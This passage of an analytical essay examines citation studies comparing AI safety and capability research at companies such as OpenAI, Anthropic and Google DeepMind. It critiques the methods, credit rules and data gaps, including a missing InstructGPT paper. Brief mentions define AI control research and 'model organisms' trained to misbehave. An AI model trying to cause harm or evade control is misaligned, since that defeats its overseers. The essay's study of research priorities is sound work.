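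Citations within a field and year fit a lognormal curve, on which 3.5 points corresponds to about 10% more citations for a mid-ranked paper. A 20% lead would require nearly a hundred times the computing power, so most of that lead probably has other causes.

This evidence is weaker for the most expensive projects. Only 39% of the papers stated both the type and number of GPUs, and the measure leaves out how long the GPUs ran. Companies also describe some of their largest models in reports that are never presented at a conference. Computing power could still be essential for the few papers that become famous, even if it matters little for ordinary ones.

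Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many uses. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, but more strongly with their total speed. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they found no clear difference in GPU use between academic and industry papers. Their data are also incomplete, and 46% of surveyed authors said they had used more GPUs than their paper stated. Hao and colleagues warn that reputation and personal networks could explain part of the link between computing resources and citations.

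Companies may also get more citations because they hire researchers who are already prominent. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) followed 60,701 AI researchers and found that those who moved from universities to companies had the highest citation averages. Hagendorff and Meding could not separate the effect of such hiring from the effect of working at a company.

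Liang and colleagues partly accounted for researchers' citation records by comparing teams with similar average h-indexes. Industry teams kept their lead over academic teams among the top 10% of teams by h-index, the top half and the bottom quarter. In the table above, adjusting for seniority and h-index hardly changes the lead of industry-only teams but cuts the lead of joint teams by about 10 points. This is consistent with the average h-index of senior researchers, which was 23 on both industry and academic teams and 32 on joint teams.

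An average can hide one famous co-author, and an h-index doesn't measure talent that has yet to show up in citations. But Färber and Tampakis note that Jurowetzki and colleagues also found that researchers' citations initially rose after they joined a company. Prominence before the move would not by itself explain that rise.

### Topics, models and code

Companies concentrate on popular topics. In Färber and Tampakis's data, papers with company authors accounted for about 7% of all keywords matched to AI subfields, but for more than twice that share in computer vision and almost none in the theoretical foundations of AI. Hagendorff and Meding found that two fast-growing topics, adversarial methods and reinforcement learning, became common in industry papers about two years earlier than in academic ones. A topic's early papers get more citations as the topic grows, so this timing alone could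 give companies a lead in citations.

Adjusting for topic doesn't remove the lead, however. Färber and Tampakis describe a study by Joel Klinger and colleagues of about 90,000 arXiv preprints, in which papers with company authors had more citations even after adjusting for topic, year and number of institutions. Liang and colleagues adjusted only for five broad subfields, such as robotics and computer vision, so part of their remaining 20% may come from narrower topics.

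Another explanation is that companies release models and software that researchers have to cite in later papers. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a programming library from Meta that is widely used in AI research. This would help explain the companies' famous papers, but nobody has yet counted how much of the companies' lead comes from such citations.

Releasing code can't explain the lead in general, because companies have usually released less of it. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) surveyed language-processing papers and found that 94% of academic papers and 75% of industry papers had public code. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) estimates from 94 NeurIPS papers that the odds of releasing code were about 78% lower for all-industry teams than for all-academic ones. The gap may have closed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026)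 compares how often the two groups share code, data and other details needed to repeat an experiment. Industry papers shared them more often in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could be due to chance.

Contrary to the usual result, Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, found that purely academic papers had more citations after two years than purely industrial ones, and that joint papers had the most. Only about 470 of the roughly 9,250 papers in the sample were purely industrial. All the papers had public code, and they came from just four areas of AI that Houssard chose, including the declining field of expert systems. The result still shows that the companies' lead depends on which papers a study includes. Industrial code had more stars on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, which suggests that people find it useful even when they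 don't cite the paper.

### Publicity and selective publication

Company papers get more publicity. Färber and Tampakis used a score from Altmetric.com, which combines mentions in the news, blogs, social media and policy documents. Company papers averaged 28.6 and university papers 12.0, although the median was 3 in both groups. But the score correlated only weakly with citations. Joint papers averaged only 12.9 and still had four times as many citations as university papers, so papers can get far more citations without much more publicity. Houssard found that papers with industry authors gather citations faster. Publicity could explain this, but the results could also be immediately useful.

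Companies can also raise their average citations per paper by publishing only their best work. University researchers need publications to get jobs and promotions, while company researchers can leave minor results unpublished. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that industry researchers published fewer papers a year but had about twice as many citations per paper, and suggested selective publishing as an explanation.

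Suppose a company and a university do equally good work, and citations to their papers follow the same lognormal distribution, but the company withholds the half of its papers that would be cited least. The mean number of citations to its published papers would rise by about 75%, and the median would more than double. No company can select papers this accurately, since even expert reviewers are poor at predicting citations, but much less accurate selection could still produce a 20% lead.

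Houssard offers some evidence that companies are selective about what they publish. Only 4.7% of the purely industrial papers were later formally published, compared with 23.2% of the academic ones, and industry authors chose higher-impact venues. But nearly all of these papers were already on arXiv, where anyone could cite them. Testing the explanation properly would require a list of the studies that companies never released, and no outside researcher has one.

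I think company papers' modest lead most likely comes from selective publication and early work on growing topics, because the available adjustments correct for these least well. Widely used models and tools better explain the very large gap in averages.

### Company authors in safety and capability research

If company researchers write a larger share of safety papers than of capability papers, a raw comparison of citations partly reflects the higher average for company papers. Strauss and colleagues found that companies produced 37% of safety papers and 29% of all generative AI papers. Färber and Tampakis found that company papers averaged 83.6 citations and university papers 17.2. If those averages applied regardless of topic, safety papers would average about 42 citations and generative AI papers about 36, a 15% difference due entirely to the larger share of company papers in safety.

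If company papers have only the 20% lead that remained after Liang and colleagues' adjustments, the same difference in authorship would give safety papers a lead of only about 1.5%. Company authorship can therefore distort a comparison of averages much more than a comparison of typical papers. The distortion also depends on which companies are involved, since a few more Google papers could affect it more than many from smaller firms.

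The bias may have been smaller in the past. Hagendorff and Meding searched industry and academic papers for terms such as "AI safety", fairness, privacy and security, and the shares using them differed by only about 3 percentage points.

An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing university safety papers with university capability papers, and company safety papers with company capability papers. This wouldn't remove company influence completely. Hagendorff and Meding found that 15% to 20% of the papers with no company authors acknowledged a company, so the analyst would need to check the acknowledgements as well as the authors' employers.

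## Comparing the safety and capability research of the leading AI companies

In 2025, Strauss and colleagues posted the fullest citation comparison of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and in 2026 they published a peer-reviewed version with the same sample sizes. They give each company's average citation count for all its generative AI research and chart its safety citations, but they don't give separate averages for safety papers and other papers.

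### How the comparison works

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025. Every paper had an author at one of the five companies or at one of six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They found most of the papers by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They also took research, including blog posts, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and counted all of it as generative AI.

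They classed 1,178 of the papers as "safety and reliability" research. They first used a keyword search to find papers that mentioned a word such as "risk", "control", "trust" or "evaluation", then used a language model to filter out about two thirds of those. Their definition covers research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models more reliable, both before and after release. It also covers performance benchmarking, so a paper that tests how well models write code could count as safety work. The remaining papers are not all capability work, because many simply apply language models in fields such as medicine or finance.

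The study uses fractional counting, which splits a paper and its citations among institutions in proportion to their authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, then OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. Dividing each institution's citations by its papers gives these averages:

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
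| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Google DeepMind has more citations than the four most-cited universities combined, although those four have almost three times as many papers. Every company also averages more citations per paper than every university. The university averages range from 17 at New York University to 30 at Washington.

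The order of the companies is less certain. Meta's average is based on only 64 papers, and Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website. Cottier and colleagues, who covered all AI research from 2010 to mid-2023, included nearly one Meta paper for every three from Google and DeepMind. In the newer data, the ratio is one to fifteen. The two studies cover different topics and years, but such a large gap suggests that many Meta papers are missing. Nobody knows whether the missing papers have more or fewer citations than those included.

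The averages also aren't adjusted for the age of the papers. Anthropic started in 2021, so none of its papers has had as long to gather citations as OpenAI's papers from 2020. Counting citations over the same number of years after each paper's publication would probably narrow OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

### The test for highly cited papers

In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues test whether company papers are more likely than university papers to be among the 1% most cited, after accounting for the type of safety research. They use logistic regression to model the odds of this based on the type of research and whether the paper comes from a company or a university, allowing the company advantage to differ by type. They report that the probability rises from below 1–2% for university papers to about 9% for company papers, which they describe as a 4.5-fold increase in the odds.

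The 9% figure can't be the average for company papers. The top 1% of the 9,439 papers is 94 papers, and the sample has 2,540 company papers before fractional counting. Even if companies had written all 94, the average probability would be 3.7%, so the 9% must apply only to some types of research. The figure of 4.5 is the ratio of the two probabilities, 9% and 2%. The ratio of their odds would be about 4.8.

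The result suggests that companies' lead doesn't come only from their choice of safety topics. But the 94 top papers are spread over eight types of safety research, plus everything else, so some of the estimates must depend on a handful of papers. The model doesn't adjust for publication year, team size or the authors' earlier records. In studies that adjust for such things, company papers keep only a modest lead over similar university papers. The model also treats papers with no citation data as having no citations.

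### Where the tables disagree

Safety papers make up 15% of the companies' papers in the study, or 17% with fractional counting. One table lists 383 company papers on safety and 2,157 under "All Generative AI". That row must exclude the safety papers, because the sample reaches its total of 9,439 papers only if they are added to it. Dividing 383 by 2,157 therefore overstates safety's share, giving 18%.

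The descriptions of the method differ too. The main text describes filling in missing citation counts, while the appendix describes assigning counts from Google Scholar without limiting this to the missing ones, so it is unclear whether the results mix counts from two databases. The study also names three different OpenAI models as the one that sorted the papers. This inconsistency matters less, although different models would probably sort borderline papers differently.

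### Safety papers against other papers in the same company

Strauss and colleagues chart each institution's citations for safety research in eight categories and print the number for every category with at least 150. Those numbers add up to about 6,800 for Anthropic, 5,500 for OpenAI and 5,000 for Google DeepMind, far more than for any of the six universities.

These totals don't directly give average citations per paper, because the matching chart of paper counts leaves out every category with fewer than ten papers. For companies as small as Anthropic and OpenAI, that could be most of the categories. But the totals can still show whether a company's safety papers average more citations than its other papers, which is true if safety papers make up a larger share of its citations than of its papers.

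| Company | Safety's share of citations | All papers | Safety has the higher average if it has fewer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 83% | 62 | 52 papers |
| OpenAI | 31% | 64 | 20 papers |
| Google DeepMind | 7% | 969 | About 70 papers |

Google DeepMind has somewhere between 100 and 150 safety papers, according to the chart. That works out to roughly 35 to 55 citations per safety paper, compared with about 75 for the company's other papers. The printed figures for Anthropic and OpenAI aren't enough to tell whether their safety papers are cited more or less than their other papers.

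The comparison is clearer when the five companies are pooled, because the study reports that together they have 255 safety papers and 1,272 others. Judging by the chart's labels, the safety papers have 18,000 to 20,000 citations in total, an average of between 70 and 80 each, or slightly more with the unlabelled categories. The other papers average about 80. On these figures, the companies' safety papers are cited about as often as the rest of their generative AI research.

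Anyone who needs exact averages should be able to calculate them from the replication code and supplementary materials linked in the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025). Strauss and his co-authors work at the project, a research group at the Social Science Research Council. Any gaps in the data would still affect the result, and one of them is large enough to change the answer.

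### One missing paper

Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit InstructGPT, OpenAI's paper on training with human feedback. The paper had 13,000 citations, and they treat all its authors as OpenAI staff, so OpenAI should get full credit for it. Without it, OpenAI's average is

17,709 / 64 ≈ 277

(The table gives 278 because the number of papers is rounded.) With it, the average is

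(17,709 + 13,000) / (64 + 1) ≈ 472

The data already contain an earlier web version of the same work, with no citation count. If the paper replaced that entry instead of being added as a new one, the average would be about 480. Either way, a single paper raises OpenAI's average by 70% and accounts for 42% of its citations, without any change in the influence of the other 64 papers.

The effect on safety research is even larger. The study's definition of alignment includes making a model helpful and getting it to act as people intend, so InstructGPT would count as alignment research. OpenAI's safety total would rise from about 5,500 citations to 18,500. Anthropic, which leads the published chart, would drop to second place with little more than a third of OpenAI's total. Across all five companies, safety papers would average about 125 citations, over 50% more than other papers, instead of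 roughly the same number.

However, InstructGPT could also count as capability work, since it is the paper that Cottier and colleagues credit with instruction tuning. The classification changes what OpenAI's figures seem to show:

| InstructGPT | Safety's share of OpenAI's citations | Safety has the higher average if it has fewer than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | 31% | 20 of 64 papers |
| Counted as safety | 60% | 40 of 65 papers |
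| Counted as capability | 18% | 12 of 65 papers |

If OpenAI has 30 safety papers, for example, they outperform its other papers in the second row but underperform them in the third. So whether OpenAI's safety research outperforms its capability research may depend on how one paper is classified.

Adding InstructGPT alone would favour OpenAI over any company whose famous papers are still missing, so an analyst should look for other gaps before publishing a new ranking. The GPT-3 paper is an obvious one to check, since OpenAlex had failed to link it to OpenAI in 2023.

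### The ranking from 2023

An older comparison by Cottier and colleagues accounted better for the age of papers by using their three-year citation window. They analysed 66,175 AI papers that leading companies published between 2010 and June 2023. They counted DeepMind separately from the rest of Google, with which it merged its AI work in 2023. Of the companies they compared this way, OpenAI had the highest average citations per paper (125), followed by DeepMind (91), Meta (56), Google (43) and Microsoft (23). Anthropic was too new to include.

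These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They end about six months after the release of ChatGPT, and papers from 2020 onwards had not completed their citation window. They also cover all AI research and do not separate out safety research. But they still show how much merging DeepMind with Google can change a result. The combined average would be about 46, half of DeepMind's own figure, because Google had 13 times as many papers.

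Cottier and colleagues also tested whether the differences went beyond a few famous papers. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every paper from one company with every paper from another. Their results imply that a randomly chosen OpenAI paper had more citations than a randomly chosen DeepMind paper about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. For a Meta paper compared with a Google paper, the figure was only 52%, although Meta's average was 30% higher. With thousands of papers from each company, even this small difference was statistically significant.

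### Influence without citations

Cottier and colleagues measured influence without citations, by counting how often developers adopted each company's ideas. They listed 26 techniques with at least one company author, such as the Transformer and learning from human feedback, and traced each to the paper that introduced it. They then read the papers on the ten largest publicly documented language models to see which techniques each model used. Across the ten models, they counted 55 uses of Google's techniques, 19 of OpenAI's and 13 of Meta's.

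Counting adoptions reverses part of the citation ranking. Google, excluding DeepMind, had about a third of OpenAI's citations per paper but almost three times as many adoptions. Google published thousands of papers that few people cited, which lowered its average citations per paper but not its number of adoptions. A small number of its papers supplied much of the design of modern language models.

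Adoption also has weaknesses as a measure. Google or DeepMind built four of the ten models, and Meta built two, so some adoptions were companies using their own ideas. Cottier and colleagues excluded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for lack of public information, so none of the ten models came from OpenAI, and all 19 adoptions of OpenAI's techniques were by other developers. The list of techniques is also partly a matter of judgement. Removing one technique, the use of prompts to teach a model a task by example, would put Meta ahead of OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues call their choices somewhat arbitrary and advise particular caution.

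A similar count for safety research would be very useful. It would list safety techniques, trace them to their origins and record which companies use them in released models. This would distinguish safety papers that changed how developers build their systems from those that other researchers only discuss. But the count would depend on what companies disclose, and it would miss research meant to warn or to measure, which can be influential without giving developers a technique to use.

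### Who gets credit for a joint paper

Cottier and colleagues give a company full credit for any paper that at least one of its researchers co-wrote, while Strauss and colleagues split the credit. Others credit only the institution that led the work. Suppose a company has nine papers of its own with 50 citations each, and one of its researchers is among the ten authors of a university-led paper with 1,000 citations. The company's total is 1,450 citations with full credit, 550 if credit is split equally among authors, and 450 if only the lead institution is credited.

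| Rule | Papers credited | Citations credited | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit | 10 | 1,450 | 145 |
| Fractional counting | 9.1 | 550 | 60 |
| Lead institution only | 9 | 450 | 50 |

The company looks almost three times as successful with full credit as it does when only the lead institution gets credit. Cottier and colleagues argue that their rule makes little difference, because only 3.6% of their papers involved more than one of the selected companies. That addresses joint papers between companies but not papers they wrote with universities, which could affect some companies much more than others.

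Companies appear to dominate safety research when papers are counted by any author's affiliation, but not when they are counted by which organisation led them. In the 2026 classification of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, 107 safety papers had an author from Google DeepMind, 74 had one from OpenAI and 51 had one from Anthropic. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, fewer than the 48 led by MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, and the 46 led by Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

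No rule for assigning credit suits every purpose. A company researcher who advises a student may supply the central idea or only a few comments, and an author list doesn't show which. Fractional counting treats the two cases the same and gives the lead author no more credit than anyone else. Counting only lead institutions ignores mentoring. (The conference data credits programmes such as MATS even when a paper names them only in its acknowledgements.) Full credit is suitable for measuring what research a company took part in, but not how much it contributed.

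### What the companies publish

Paper counts show which safety topics the companies publish on. Delaney and colleagues searched for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, that dealt with making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They counted a paper as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author worked there. This definition of safety research is much narrower than the one Strauss and colleagues use, and leaves out most research on bias, policy and harm from released products.

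The 80 papers they found included 31 on human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on testing for dangerous abilities. The other seven categories had 11 papers between them. They found none on risks from interactions between AI systems, and none on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

The gaps may reflect the state of the field more than the companies' choices. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference data are about control, and 5 are about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. Still, the three companies' research concentrates on human feedback, the topic with the most obvious commercial value.

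Another count covered research listed on the companies' own websites up to 2025: 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Each was classified as safety research or not by using a language model on its title. Safety's share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. But the count missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes alignment research, and one reader quickly listed 15 entries that appeared only there. Including them could weaken or reverse Anthropic's decline. Even if the trends are right, safety's share is hard to compare between companies because a blog post on a company's front page and a paper in a research index are very different units.

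### Whether one company's safety research has more influence

People often use these figures to argue that a particular company leads in safety research. The published chart favours Anthropic, but adding InstructGPT favours OpenAI. In ETO's data, which count work on robustness and bias as safety research, Google's safety articles from 2019 to 2024 average 199.5 citations, compared with 99.7 for Microsoft's and 70.5 for Meta's. ETO's table covers only the ten companies with the most safety articles, which don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't be used to compare them with Google.

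Meta is far ahead of both Google and Microsoft in Strauss and colleagues' averages for generative AI, but behind both in ETO's averages for safety. The studies differ in subject, period and rules for assigning credit, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

Google's lead in ETO's data also comes mostly from its most-cited papers. About a third of its safety articles (119 of 363) are among the 10% most cited for their year, and these average 540 citations. The other 244 average about 33, compared with about 26 for Microsoft's safety articles outside the top 10%. So Google's average is twice Microsoft's overall, but only about a quarter higher when the top 10% are excluded.

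Even the companies' lead over universities depends on the measure. In ETO's data, Carnegie Mellon has 646 safety articles with an average of 90.3 citations, or about 58,000 in total. That is below Google's 72,000 but well above Microsoft's 33,000. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for generative AI safety research than any university. These companies are strongest in generative AI, so the finding may not hold for safety research in general.

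### Whether safety outperforms capability within a company

The evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind's safety papers appear to have fewer citations than its other generative AI papers, and most of the large companies in ETO's data average fewer citations for safety papers than for AI papers as a whole. OpenAI's result depends on InstructGPT. Safety papers receive most of Anthropic's citations, but they may also make up most of its papers.

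None of these comparisons adjusts for the age or topic of the papers. Safety papers tend to be newer, which lowers their average citation counts, while the growth of the field raises citations to the early ones. Anthropic also has very little other research to compare its safety work with. If it has 50 safety papers, it has the equivalent of only 12 others, and those 12 are limited to what it chose to release.

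A fair test would compare all of a company's safety research with all of its capability research, but every company has strong reasons to keep its most valuable capability results secret. If a company withholds papers that would have had many citations, the average for its capability papers is too low, and its safety research looks more influential by comparison than it should. If it withholds mostly minor results, the capability average is too high, and its safety research looks less influential than it should.

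### Whether a company's influence is rising

A company's total citations can never fall, and would keep rising for years even if it stopped doing research, so a rising total isn't evidence of rising influence. To detect a trend, an analyst would have to compare papers from different years at the same length of time after publication, and allow for the growth in citations across the field. Neither the table of averages nor the chart of safety citations in Strauss and colleagues' study does this. Cottier and colleagues split their data into 2010–2016 and 2017–2023 and found that Google and Microsoft had the most citations in both periods, which shows a stable lead in totals but not a trend.

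Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published noticeably fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, which complicates the comparison. They cite a *Financial Times* report by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris that the company might be withholding research for competitive reasons. They also point out that DeepMind had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI product.

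Some of the fall in output may not be real, because databases are slow to add recent papers, which would produce a decline everywhere. Output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, and the universities have no product to protect by publishing less. But Google DeepMind's output fell most steeply, so a delay that affected everyone equally would not explain all of its decline.

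Publishing less can make a company look more influential. If Google DeepMind had released another 50 papers in 2024, each with 10 citations by March 2025, its average would have been about 69 citations instead of 72. New papers have had the least time to collect citations, so holding them back raises the average even though the company has contributed less.

### Whether a company cares more about safety

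Citations are poor evidence of a company's priorities because they show how other researchers used its papers. The number of safety papers a company publishes, or their share of its publications, is better evidence, though that share depends on what the company chooses to release as well as what it studies.

A hypothetical company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects. It publishes 15 of the safety projects and 8 of the capability projects, so safety makes up 65% of its publications but only 20% of its research. A second company with the same projects publishes 10 of the safety projects and 40 of the capability projects, so safety makes up 20% of its publications. Judged by publications, the first company looks more than three times as committed to safety, although both do the same research.

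Companies also have reasons to withhold safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments. Papers on defending models against attack could show attackers what they need to overcome. Sometimes staff don't want to spend time writing a paper. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, which may partly explain why it makes up such a large share of published safety research. A company that puts most of its safety effort into defending its models against misuse could publish little of that work.

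Even a complete list of safety projects wouldn't show why companies did them. Delaney and colleagues write that companies have commercial incentives to do safety research because it improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulations and can make their products more useful. They note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motivation for all three companies when they began, but they left the companies' values out of their analysis because it was unclear how those values would affect which research the companies chose. Better evidence of priorities would include how many staff and how much computing power a company assigns to safety, and whether it has delayed a product because of what its safety researchers found.

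### The case for making these comparisons

People who make these comparisons can reply that they don't need a precise ranking. The AI Disclosures Project uses its figures to argue that companies increasingly set the agenda for AI research, at least for applied work, and that their agenda neglects what happens after people start using a product. That argument only requires a large gap between companies and universities. Even without OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, whose averages are the least reliable, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have a combined average of 61 citations, almost three times the universities' 22. Other researchers therefore cite these companies' papers more on average, though this doesn't show that working at a company causes the difference.

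The group's summary says that 96% of the companies' safety output stops before a product's release, but the study's figures don't show this. The remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers, and it comes from searching titles and abstracts for words related to topics such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

Defenders can also point out that some results stay the same when the method changes. Cottier and colleagues found the same top five companies by total citations whether they counted citations for one year after the year of publication, for three years or without any limit. They also published several measures, so readers can see that OpenAI leads on citations per paper while Google leads on adoption.

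Public data makes errors easier to find. Strauss and colleagues corrected their paper after a reader at Oregon State University spotted a mistake in the first version. Delaney and colleagues found that faulty code had left relevant papers out of the first version of their study, so they issued a new one and kept the original available. Without such studies, funders and journalists would have to rely on the companies' reputations, which nobody can check in the same way.

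This is a good defence of collecting the data and using it for broad questions, but a much weaker one of ranking Anthropic against OpenAI, because each has only about 60 papers in the sample and one omitted paper reverses their order in safety research. Delaney and colleagues' list of neglected topics is probably more useful to a funder than a ranking, because it shows where the companies have published little. The funder can then ask the companies directly whether they are doing more in private.
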